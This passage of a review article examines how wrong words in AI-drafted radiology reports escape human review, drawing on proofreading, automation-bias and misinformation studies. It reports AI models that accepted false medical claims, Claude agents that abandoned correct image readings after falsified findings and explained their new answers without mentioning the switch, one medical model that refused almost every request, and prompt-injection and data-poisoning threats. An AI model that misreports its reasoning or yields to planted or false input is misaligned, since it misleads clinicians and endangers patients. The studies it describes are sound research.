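The shortened diagnosis can then return to radiology. If the clinician copies it into the request for the next scan, the radiologist will read "known haemangioma", and the diagnosis, now missing its hedge, will look like medical history. A drafting model that receives the reason for the examination will process the same words.

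Copying can also make a wrong word look better supported than it is. If a physician copies a conclusion that names the wrong side into the notes, a colleague might later see "left upper lobe" in both the report and the notes and take the agreement as confirmation.

By the time of treatment, the remaining safeguards depend on who is acting on the report. A surgeon about to remove a kidney has a strong reason to look at the images first, but a family doctor deciding whether a nodule needs another CT may have only the text.

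### False statements in hospital notes

An AI tool that recognised false statements could stop some of these errors. In February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a large test of this ability in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Mount Sinai in New York, which led the work, describes the three kinds of text used in *Can Medical AI Lie?*: real hospital discharge summaries with one invented recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk.

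According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers gave the models each prompt once in neutral wording and ten times with a named logical fallacy, such as circular reasoning. They then recorded whether the model accepted the false claim.

The models accepted false claims in about 32% of cases overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports a rate of 46.1% for the discharge summaries and 8.9% for the Reddit myths. One of the study's leaders told Reuters that the rate for the discharge summaries was almost 47%.

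Accounts differ more on the study's size. Dennstädt and HealthExec give 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, Reuters gives 20 models and more than a million, and Mount Sinai mentions nine leading models and more than a million prompts. The similar percentages suggest that the main result doesn't depend on which count is right.

Models differed greatly in how often they accepted false statements. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, while several others, including the small model Gemma-3-4b-it, accepted more than 60%. Medical models were not necessarily better. One of them, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost anything, which would make it useless for summarising reports.

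The false claims in the discharge summaries differed from those on Reddit, so the gap in results may not be due to the type of document. Reddit myths may be easier for models to detect because many websites have already debunked them. The fallacy prompts are better evidence on this point because they changed only the wording around a claim. According to Dennstädt, the models accepted more false statements when the prompt added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed them. When it added that many people supported the statement, acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points.

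For altered descriptors, even 46.1% may be too optimistic. General medical knowledge lets a model reject cold milk as a treatment for bleeding, but it doesn't help the model detect that a report consistently places a nodule in the wrong lung. The named models include GPT-4o and Llama 3, both from 2024. Newer models may be better at rejecting implausible advice, but they still need something to compare a plausible wrong word with.

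### False findings when the model has the scan

The scan would provide that comparison. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested whether AI agents use it. An agent here is a language model that can run other software, such as an image-analysis tool, while it works on a question.

The researchers gave four of Anthropic's Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each model first answered from the image alone. The researchers then gave the model the opposite of the true finding and asked again. In one version, the false finding came from an image-analysis tool that the model had chosen to run. In another, it was a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The results below cover only questions that the model first answered correctly.

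| Model | Correct at the start | Switched to the wrong answer after a false tool result | Switched after a false claim attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

All four models usually abandoned a correct answer when the false claim was attributed to a radiologist, either by name or just as "radiologist". The samples are small, and the researchers tested far fewer than the 251 questions they had planned, so the measured rates could be well off. Even so, the difference between the last two columns is unlikely to be due to chance for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

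Its cause is less clear, because the two versions differed in more than the source. The radiologist's claim always appeared in the conversation, while the tool's result appeared only if the model ran the tool. Sonnet 5 ran it for only 8 of the 15 questions, so its rate when it received the false result was 3 in 8. The tool's output also looked like computer data, whereas the radiologist's claim was an ordinary sentence. Roy and colleagues accept that any of these differences could have contributed.

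In 16 of 18 cases, Opus 5 gave the same answer whether the tool was right or wrong, which suggests that the tool had little effect on its answers. This makes its single error with the tool less impressive, because a hospital would want a model that uses correct results and rejects false ones.

Deferring to a radiologist can be sensible for a model. On their own, these models answered between 72% and 90% of the questions correctly, and a real radiologist's opinion would often improve on that. But the same deference could let a wrong word in a signed report override the model's correct reading of the scan. A department shouldn't count an AI tool as an independent check on a report just because the tool also receives the image.

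The models' explanations rarely revealed the switch. In one case, Opus 5 first described both sides of the diaphragm as normally domed. After the false claim, it described overexpanded lungs and no normal dome in the same image, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". The researchers used another language model to search the explanations of wrong answers for any mention of a disagreement. It found two among the 13 explanations in one group and none in the other ten groups, though no person checked its labels.

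Anyone auditing only the final explanation would see a confident description of the image. To detect whether the report changed the model's answer, a hospital would need to have the model answer from the scan alone, store that answer, and compare it with the one the model gives after receiving the report.

An instruction to verify automated findings against the image may help a little. With it, Haiku 4.5 switched in 9 of 18 cases after a false tool result, down from 15. The other results improved or stayed level, but none of the improvements was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers tested the instruction only on tool results, not on the radiologist's claim, which caused more errors in every model.

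### Deliberate alterations

Anyone with access to one of these steps could also change a descriptor on purpose. The Radiological Society of North America's release *Special Report Highlights LLM Cybersecurity Threats in Radiology* (2025) describes attacks on the AI model, for example by adding false information to its training data, and attacks on the systems around it, where an attacker could manipulate data or the results of image analysis. A corrupted model would usually affect the draft, which a radiologist still has to check, but stored records could be changed after sign-off. Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli, the report's lead author, says patients should be aware of the risks but not overly worried.

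Hidden instructions in the material a medical model processes can also make it produce harmful output. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) found this with four models.

An attacker who replaced the scan would remove the best means of checking the text. *Fake medical images pose 'high-stakes' risk, study finds* (Lapid, 2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists reviewed 264 X-rays, half of them AI-generated. Only 41% of the radiologists spontaneously noticed the fakes when they didn't know the study's purpose. This figure doesn't measure how often radiologists catch altered descriptors, because spotting a fake image is a different task from spotting a wrong word. The study does show that checking a report against its image is reliable only if the image is genuine.

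Confirmed cases of someone rewording a signed radiology report are hard to find. Such changes may be rare, or they may be mistaken for dictation errors. The two closest confirmed cases involve records that were false from the start, and neither depended on AI.

The Associated Press (2014) reported that a technician at Perry Hospital in the US state of Georgia had pleaded guilty to computer forgery and reckless conduct. Prosecutors said she had entered nearly 1,300 negative mammogram results in 2009 and 2010 without a radiologist reviewing the scans. Ten were positive, and two of the patients died, although it was unclear whether cancer was the cause. Her lawyer said she had been overwhelmed and fallen behind at work. The hospital's parent company confirmed the fraud, according to Relias Media's *Hospital confirms results were faked*.

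Most of the women had nothing wrong, so nearly all of the results happened to be correct, which made the fraud hard to find by checking wording. A radiologist who re-read 50 of the mammograms at random would have had about a one-in-three chance of including one of the ten wrong results. AuntMinnie's *Ga. technologist gets jail time for entering false mammo records* reports that a quality check exposed the fraud by finding hundreds of studies that had gone through without being read by a radiologist. Checking who read each scan can therefore reveal fraud that a review of the wording could miss.

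*Wuxi hospital accused of rampant fraud* (Wang, 2024) describes an official investigation that found staff at a hospital in Wuxi, China, had invented records of hospital stays to claim insurance money. An ultrasound technician supported the records with images copied from real patients. The authorities later fined the hospital 58.95 million yuan (about $8.2 million) and revoked its licence, according to *Wuxi hospital fined and shut down due to illegal use of funds* (Zou, 2024). Comparing each record with its image might not have exposed the fraud, because the technician chose images that fitted the invented illness. The investigation began after a doctor at the hospital reported irregularities to the media.

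## How often readers catch wrong wording

Researchers usually measure how often readers notice wrong wording by planting errors in reports and asking radiologists to find them. These radiologists know that errors are present and have no other task, so their catch rates are probably close to the best that careful proofreading can achieve. A radiologist signing reports late in a busy shift will probably catch fewer errors.

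### Radiologists searching for planted errors

In the best-known study of this kind, *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Gertz and colleagues (2024) collected 200 X-ray, CT and MRI reports from one institution and planted 150 errors in 100 of them. Six radiologists then searched the reports for errors, mainly so that the researchers could compare them with a language model. The two senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors on average. The two attendings averaged 80.0%, as did the two residents.

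The better of the two senior radiologists caught 142 of the 150 errors, or 94.7%. RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* gives 89.3% as the average for the two, so the other must have caught about 126, or 84%. With only two readers in each grade, the study can't show how much of the gap between grades comes from experience and how much from the individual readers.

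Wrong-side errors were among the easier ones to catch. Hall (2024) reports in *Can GPT-4 Improve Accuracy in Radiology Reports?* that senior radiologists caught 91% of them and residents 89%, and gives no figure for attendings. These are good results for proofreading, but the senior radiologists still missed about one in eleven even though they were looking for errors.

The readers also took longer than a working radiologist might. Senior radiologists spent an average of 51 seconds on each report, attendings 43 and residents 67. A separate proofread at the senior radiologists' pace would take longer than the 29 seconds per examination that AI drafts saved at Northwestern.

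Gertz and colleagues suspected that their catch rates were too high, because people often work more carefully when they know someone is watching. They also accepted that planted errors don't reflect the full variety of real ones.

A larger group of readers did worse. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, planted 64 errors in 50 of 100 Chinese emergency reports and gave the set to 12 radiologists, four from each grade. The best reader, a senior radiologist, caught 93.8% of the errors, and the worst, a resident, caught 35.9%. The percentages below pool each reader's published counts by grade.

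| Type of error (number planted) | Senior radiologists | Attendings | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong side (18) | 88% | 75% | 57% |
| Missing word or phrase (12) | 75% | 67% | 44% |
| Inserted or substituted word (8) | 88% | 59% | 41% |
| Spelling (14) | 77% | 64% | 54% |
| Other, including dates and units (12) | 77% | 65% | 23% |
| All errors (64) | 81% | 68% | 45% |

(One attending's counts by type add up to three fewer than that person's total, so some of the attending figures should be slightly higher.)

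Residents caught fewer than half of the errors in the "missing word" category, which includes some of the most dangerous changes in the ranked table. The researchers give the example of a report that reads "fracture" instead of "no fracture". Residents did worst on the "other" category, which includes confusing centimetres with millimetres. They evidently missed many such errors, though a "9 cm nodule" may look absurd to an experienced radiologist.

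The share of wrong-side errors that individual radiologists caught ranged from 28% for one resident to 100% for one attending. Some of this spread may come from the study's design. The researchers split the radiologists into two groups of six. They compared the first group with a language model that had only written instructions, and the second with a model that had also received six example reports, one of them with a wrong side. The first group caught 61% of wrong-side errors and the second caught 85%. It is unclear from the paper whether the radiologists in the second group also saw the examples. If they did, a few examples may be an easy way to improve proofreading, but the second group may also have had better readers.

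The readers rarely flagged correct wording. Each raised between two and eight false alarms over the 100 reports, and the resident with the lowest catch rate raised four. The residents therefore flagged too few phrases, and they could have queried many more before becoming a nuisance to colleagues.

Spending more time did not always mean catching more errors either. The emergency-report readers took between 109 and 193 seconds per report, at least twice as long as the average senior radiologist in the Gertz study, and most of them caught fewer errors. The studies used reports in different languages and planted different errors, so the comparison can't show how extra time affects any one reader. It does suggest that a department can't judge how good a review is by how long it takes.

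The two studies also differ on which reports are harder. In the Gertz study, all three grades did slightly better on CT and MRI reports than on X-ray reports. Senior radiologists, for example, caught 92% on CT and MRI and 86% on X-rays. In the emergency set, the pooled catch rate was about 59% for CT and MRI and 71% for X-rays. A department should therefore test both kinds of report before deciding where its reviewers need most help.

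Planted errors might be unusually easy or hard to spot, but Shen and colleagues also tested readers on errors that appear to have been genuine. They collected another 100 reports from two other hospitals, half of which had failed those hospitals' quality control. The faulty half contained 60 errors, of which a resident caught 61.7% and an attending 71.7%. The attending's result is close to the attendings' average for planted errors, which suggests that the planted errors were reasonably realistic, although one reader from each grade is thin evidence.

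### Why these catch rates are likely to flatter everyday review

Errors were far more common in both tests than they are in practice. Half of the reports in each set contained at least one, and the emergency set had 18 wrong sides in 100 reports. When the researchers ran a language model on 800 ordinary emergency reports, it found 117 real errors, only six of them wrong sides. The model may have missed others, but the difference is still large. Finding wrong sides often gives readers a reason to keep comparing sides, and they may stop if they find one in fewer than one report in a hundred.

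The readers also worked from the text alone, so they could catch an altered descriptor only if the error was evident from the text. Most of the examples Shen and colleagues give for their main error categories are contradictions between the findings and the impression. In one, a bone fragment is beside the left little finger in the findings and the right little finger in the impression. In another, the findings describe a displaced fracture of the kneecap and the impression calls it "nondisplaced". In a third, a liver lesion measures 1.2 cm in the findings and 1.2 mm in the impression.

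Neither study had a separate category for shape, certainty or change over time, so we can't apply an 89% catch rate to every row of the ranked table. The rate is most relevant to a wrong side that appears in only one section, and it is almost no help in estimating how often readers catch image-only alterations.

A radiologist signing off on a report does have the image and could catch those errors too. But they are also interpreting the scan, and nobody has told them the draft contains an error. Studies of doctors reviewing AI drafts are closer to this situation.

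### Doctors editing AI-written messages

The clearest warning comes from a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, which concerned replies to patients, not radiology. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area edited AI-drafted replies to 18 messages. Four of the drafts contained a false statement or a harmful omission. The summary doesn't mention whether the physicians were warned that some drafts were faulty.

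Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the error in each of the four faulty drafts, a catch rate of 25% to 35% depending on the draft. Only one physician fixed all four errors.

For each faulty draft, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent it without edits, and at least four others must have edited it but left the error in place. This is direct evidence that a count of edits can make a review look more thorough than it was, which the Northwestern word error rates only suggested.

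The physicians' opinions were no better as a guide to safety. PcMED Project reports that after the exercise, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% agreed that they were safe to use. If a department surveys its radiologists about a drafting tool, the answers may show whether they like it but not how many altered descriptors they sign, because they can't report errors they didn't notice.

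Radiologists may catch more errors than this in their own reports. Naming the wrong side is a more definite error than leaving something out of a friendly message, and the radiologist can check the report against the scan. Four faulty drafts are also too few to establish a general catch rate. But errors were in some ways easier to catch in the simulation than in real work, because more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty and the physicians knew they were in a study.

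Results from live use are a little more encouraging. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilots seldom used the AI drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before sending. Doctors who discard a bad draft don't pass on its errors. But the pilots commonly measured the amount of editing and the length of messages, and we can't tell from either whether a dangerous statement was left in.

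A doctor can also miss an error by not checking the draft at all. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a large Romanian hospital. Of the 126 respondents, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. These users estimated that they checked 70% of the output line by line before putting it in the record. Nearly two-thirds of them had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care.

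Unchecked drafts lower the overall catch rate even when the checking is good. A doctor who checks 70% of drafts and catches 80% of the errors in those would catch only 56% of errors overall. The real figure could be lower, because people tend to overstate how conscientious they are. It could be higher, because a doctor who doesn't check line by line may still notice an obvious mistake. Most of these users were writing letters and discharge summaries with ChatGPT, so radiologists using a purpose-built system may behave differently.

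### A chest CT pilot with planted errors

One small study comes much closer to how a radiologist works with an AI draft. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, asked one qualified radiologist and two residents to report 20 chest CT scans. Each reader used simulated AI drafts for about half of the scans and a standard template describing a normal chest for the rest. The readers had the scans open beside the text and were told to change whatever was needed to make the report accurate.

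The researchers made the drafts by having GPT-4 insert findings from the original reports into a normal template. For half of the scans, they then had GPT-4 add one to three errors, such as a false or missing finding. An experienced radiologist who had not written the reports later counted the clinically significant errors in the final versions.

The reports that started from AI drafts averaged 0.27 such errors, compared with 0.38 for those that started from the template, but the difference was not statistically significant. Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds to 435 with the AI drafts. Acosta and colleagues call the result promising but say a larger trial is needed to draw firm conclusions about radiologists' vigilance. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a company developing AI for radiology.

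A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the two methods are equally safe. There were only 30 reports with AI drafts, containing roughly eight serious errors, and 29 without, containing roughly eleven. A rough calculation from the published averages and their spread gives a 95% range from 0.45 fewer serious errors per report with AI drafts to 0.23 more. The upper end would mean one extra serious error in every four or five reports, which hospitals would be unlikely to accept. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation ignores that the same readers and scans appear repeatedly.

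The sample was too small to show that readers rarely miss errors, even if they had caught every one. About 15 of the 30 AI drafts contained planted errors. If each had contained just one and the readers had caught them all, that result still couldn't rule out a miss rate of 18%, because readers who miss 18% of errors would catch 15 in a row about one time in 20.

Another problem with using the final error count to measure safety is that it combines the drafts' benefits and harms. A good draft might remind a reader of a finding they would have forgotten to add to the template, while a bad one might lead the same reader to sign a false finding. If the drafts prevent four errors and cause four others, the total stays the same, even though the drafts have introduced a new danger. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to record whether each planted error remained in the final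 report, but they did not publish the share that readers caught.

The screen may also have made falsely reassuring errors harder to spot than falsely alarming ones, because it highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether or not the finding was correct. An effusion that GPT-4 had wrongly added would have been highlighted, but if GPT-4 had removed a real one, the draft would have contained the usual "no pleural effusion" with no highlighting.

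### What review removes from dictated notes

Human review removes many errors when part of the process is dedicated to finding them. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) made accurate transcripts of 217 hospital notes dictated in 2016. They compared each transcript with the speech recognition output, the version corrected by a professional transcriptionist and the version signed by the doctor. The notes were surgical reports, clinic notes and discharge summaries rather than radiology reports, but they contained some familiar errors. In one note, the software turned "there is distal biliary obstruction" into "there is no distal biliary obstruction".

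An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor's signature | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

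The transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91%. The doctors then about halved the remainder, from 41 to 21. This is a net change, since a doctor could have corrected some errors and introduced others. It is still valuable because it comes from routine work. The notes were already complete when the researchers selected them, so the study couldn't have made the doctors more careful.

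Doctors removed a smaller share of errors overall, cutting the total by 29%, from 461 to 328. They were evidently better at fixing errors that mattered than trivial ones. But some serious errors went uncorrected. One doctor dictated oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

A later review, *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as a benefit of human review in a passage about clinicians approving AI-drafted notes. This blurs the transcriptionists' work with the doctors'. Most of the fall came from the transcriptionists, and a hospital that moves to AI drafts may have nobody in that role. The fall from 14.7% to 7.8% after the doctors' review is a better guide to what a doctor's sign-off adds.

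Even that comparison is imperfect, because the doctors had dictated the notes themselves and could check the text against what they remembered saying, although half of them signed the note more than 23 hours after it came back. A radiologist editing an AI draft didn't choose the original words, so a wrong one may not stand out as something they would never have said. But the radiologist can look at the scan, which is much better evidence than a day-old memory.

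O'Kane and colleagues also suggest that omissions are especially hard to catch in AI-drafted notes, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. The emergency-report results fit this idea, since all three grades caught fewer missing words than wrong sides. A radiologist who reads the draft first and then looks for each finding on the scan may never look for a nodule the draft left out.

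Finding every error is difficult even for people whose only task is to find them. The two annotators in the dictation study worked independently with an accurate transcript, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found in a sample of notes. Most of the errors that only one annotator marked were minor changes to everyday words, but about a fifth involved clinical information. A single expert's list of errors, if used to measure a catch rate, will probably omit some real errors.

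### The effect of a warning

None of these studies compared warned and unwarned readers on the same reports. The fake X-ray study described earlier hints at how much a warning might matter, although it tested images, not wording. After the radiologists ranked the X-rays by technical quality, the researchers asked whether they had seen anything unusual, and 41% had noticed the fakes without being told about them. Once all the radiologists knew that fakes were present, they classified 75% of the images correctly on average, according to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*.

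The 41% and 75% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the warning raised the catch rate. The 41% is the share of radiologists, seven of the 17, who realised that something was wrong with the set as a whole. The 75% is the share of images classified correctly. Half of the images were fake, so a radiologist who guessed every time would have scored about 50%. An accuracy of 75% could also include many false alarms on genuine X-rays.

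The first result is more useful for judging sign-off. Ten of the 17 radiologists, whose task was to judge image quality, didn't mention the fake images even when asked about anything unusual. A radiologist whose task is to diagnose the patient could overlook a draft's wording in the same way. The question also gave the radiologists in the study a small prompt that nobody gives before sign-off.

Radiologists who had been warned scored between 58% and 92% on the ChatGPT images, and their years of experience made no difference. In the proofreading studies, by contrast, senior radiologists did best. Experience may teach radiologists what a report should say but not what a fake X-ray looks like, so a department's most senior staff may not be the best at catching every kind of alteration.

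### Comparing the studies

The catch rates differ so much partly because the studies tested different tasks.

| Study | Were readers warned? | Did they have the image? | Type of error | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gertz and colleagues | Yes | No | 150 mixed errors planted in radiology reports | 89% for senior radiologists, 80% for attendings and residents; for wrong side, 91% for senior radiologists and 89% for residents |
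| Shen and colleagues | Yes | No | 64 mixed errors planted in emergency radiology reports | 36% to 94%, depending on the reader; 28% to 100% for wrong side |
| Patient-message simulation (PcMED Project, Epocrates) | No warning reported | Not relevant | False statements and harmful omissions in four AI drafts | 25% to 35%, depending on the draft |
| Acosta and colleagues | Not reported | Yes | One to three errors planted in half of the AI drafts | Not reported |
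| Zhou and colleagues | No | Not relevant | Significant dictation errors left after a transcriptionist's edits | About 49%, as a net reduction at sign-off |
| Fake X-ray study (RSNA) | At first no, then yes | Yes, and the image was what they judged | AI-generated X-rays | 41% of radiologists noticed unprompted; 75% accuracy once warned |

No study reviewed here planted single altered descriptors in AI drafts and had unwarned radiologists read the drafts with the images. This is the main gap in the evidence, because radiologists work under these conditions when a department introduces AI drafting. The two proofreading studies used the right kind of text but warned the readers and left out the scans. The chest CT pilot had scans and drafts but no catch rate. Experiments that show radiologists a wrong AI diagnosis test a related weakness, but a reader can reject a wrong diagnosis and still overlook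 a single wrong word, such as "left" in place of "right".

The missing figure could be higher than those in the table, because a radiologist with the scan open can catch a margin wrongly described as "smooth" and a proofreader can't. It could also be lower, because a radiologist who has had no warning may not look at the margin again after reading the draft. Which effect is stronger probably varies by descriptor. A wrong side on an X-ray of one hand should be easier to catch than a wrong measurement among a dozen lung nodules.

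A department shouldn't assume a catch rate of 80% or 90% in a risk assessment for AI drafts until someone measures the rate for such drafts. Those figures come from readers who were warned and were looking for errors visible in the text. The two results from reviewers with no reported warning were about 49% for dictated notes and 25% to 35% for patient messages. Neither involved radiology, but 50% is a more cautious starting assumption for sign-off.

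The choice of catch rate makes a large practical difference. If a department produces 20,000 AI drafts a year and 1% of them contain a dangerous altered descriptor, a 90% catch rate would let 20 of those errors reach a signed report. A 50% catch rate would let 100 through, and the department would need other safeguards that could handle that many.

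## Why readers miss a wrong word and how to arrange the review

A radiologist can read "left upper lobe" in a draft report and sign it even though the scan open on the next screen shows a nodule on the right. Experiments in psychology and radiology suggest four causes: people check a sentence only until it seems to fit, they stop looking for errors they rarely find, they give weight to a machine's opinion, and going back to the image takes effort. A review procedure that addresses one cause may not address the others.

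### Sentences that fit well enough

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even when they know the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Erickson and Mattson, who first demonstrated it, warned participants that some questions might be faulty. According to Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, participants still answered as if the wrong name were correct 52.3% of the time, although they knew the right one.

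The illusion disappeared when the wrong name was Nixon. One explanation is that readers compare only parts of a sentence with what they know and accept the whole once enough of it matches. On this account, Moses can go unnoticed because he, like Noah, is a figure from the Bible. "Left" and "right" are similarly close, as are "smooth" and "irregular", so a sentence containing the wrong one still matches most of what the radiologist remembers from the scan. The radiologist is more likely to notice a "9 cm nodule", just as readers noticed Nixon.

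Carelessness explains only a small part of why readers miss a wrong word. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a wrong term, and every question offered "can't say" as an answer. On average, the students answered 9.7 of the 20 faulty questions as if the term were correct. Some may not have known the facts, since a separate group of 120 people knew the correct term only about 70% of the time. But in later experiments, the chance to win or lose money reduced these errors only slightly. A memo urging radiologists to read more carefully will probably have even less effect.

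Changing how people encounter the critical word seems to work better. When Erickson and Mattson moved the wrong name to the start of a statement and asked whether the statement was true or false, the error rate fell to 26.5%, though either change could be responsible. Other researchers found that expertise weakens the illusion, which fits the higher catch rates of senior radiologists in the proofreading studies. Text that is harder to read weakens it too, which is slightly worrying because AI drafts tend to be very easy to read.

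The quiz participants could rely only on their memories, whereas a radiologist can look at the scan. But the scan helps only if something prompts the radiologist to look again, and a sentence that seems to fit doesn't.

### Errors too rare to expect

People searching for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a working clinic. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases contained a cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

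The two readings differed in setting as well as in the number of cancers, since one was real work and the other was a laboratory session. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought real patients were involved, which would have reduced the effect they found. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, rare targets were no more likely to be missed than common ones, possibly because the task was easy. If so, rarity may matter less for a wrong side on an X-ray of one hand than for a wrong margin on a chest CT.

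Wrong words appear in reports less often than cancers appeared in the clinic experiment. At the rate in the Wuhan count, a radiologist signing 50 reports a day would see one that names the wrong side of the body about every six weeks.

Better drafting software could make radiologists more likely to miss its errors. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an automated system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. Suppose a department's drafts contain 100 dangerous errors a year and radiologists catch 70 of them, missing 30. If an upgrade halves the errors but the catch rate falls to 50%, radiologists will still miss 25.

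Making people wait doesn't seem to help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to solve the problem. The failures include a forced delay before answering and a display that shows searchers which areas they haven't looked at yet. A sign-off button that stays grey for ten seconds would therefore not be worth adding.

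Becker and colleagues had students search for a rare letter T among Ls. The students found more Ts when the researchers mixed in extra trials with a known target and showed the answer afterwards. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often that kind appeared in the extra trials. Searching for letters differs greatly from reading reports, but the result suggests that practice with reports that name the wrong side may not make readers better at noticing a wrongly described margin.

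### A suggestion from the machine

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, the first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of the cases with a correct suggestion and 19.8% of those with a wrong one. Very experienced readers did so for 82.3% and 45.5%, as Roy and colleagues report.

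These drops in accuracy somewhat overstate the harm, because they are measured against cases where the suggestion was right, and a correct suggestion may itself have raised accuracy. To isolate the harm, we need to know how accurately the same people read the same cases without a suggestion.

A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 made that comparison. Ten mammography readers interpreted 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The tool failed to flag a cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers' median sensitivity for those cases was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. Any effect of having seen the images before should have helped them the second time.

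Eye-tracking cameras also recorded where the readers looked. In the cases where the AI missed a cancer, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. The pauses also became slightly shorter, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, though AuntMinnie reports this for the missed cancers and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, for the false alarms. These changes are tiny next to a fall of 32 percentage points, and a supervisor watching the readers would probably have noticed nothing. An average over the whole image could hide a large drop in attention to one spot, or the readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them.

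The same readers coped better with the AI's false alarms. In the 14 cases where it flagged something harmless, their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. The comparable danger in an AI draft is an omitted or denied finding, because wording such as "No pleural effusion" gives the radiologist no reason for suspicion.

Extra time and training don't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and the others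 scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

The score covers all six cases, three of which came with sound advice in both groups. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the cases with faulty advice was about 28 points. The advice was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

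*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning and concluded that studies of harm from reliance on AI are too few and too limited in design to establish how large or lasting the effect is. That seems right about the size, but automation bias has appeared in mammography and in written cases, among novices and specialists, so a department should plan for it.

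### A wrong diagnosis and a wrong word

None of these experiments tested a wrong word in a report. Readers will at least think about a BI-RADS category or a diagnosis, because that is the main thing they have to decide. But a radiologist may agree that the nodule is suspicious for cancer, feel satisfied with the draft, and never consider whether it names the correct lung.

Readers can also be persuaded to accept a wrong category. Categories are partly a matter of judgement, and a reader who is unsure between two may sensibly give some weight to a second opinion. But hardly anyone looking at a right-sided nodule could be persuaded that it is on the left, so readers who sign "left" do so because they overlook the word.

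The experiments could therefore overstate the risk from a wrong side, which readers can check with a glance at the scan, and understate the risk from an error in the fifth measurement of a long list, which readers aren't thinking about. They are most relevant to descriptors that require judgement, such as margin, severity and certainty. The choice of review procedure also depends on whether readers are persuaded by a wrong word or overlook it, because forming an opinion early protects against persuasion but won't make anyone read the text more closely.

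### Radiologists who overruled the AI

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found that radiologists were more critical of the AI's marks than of each other's. The study used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI or one of five radiologists marked suspicious areas, and one of four other radiologists then reviewed the marks and could accept, dismiss or add to them. The researchers randomly assigned who went first and whether the second reader knew if the marks came from an AI.

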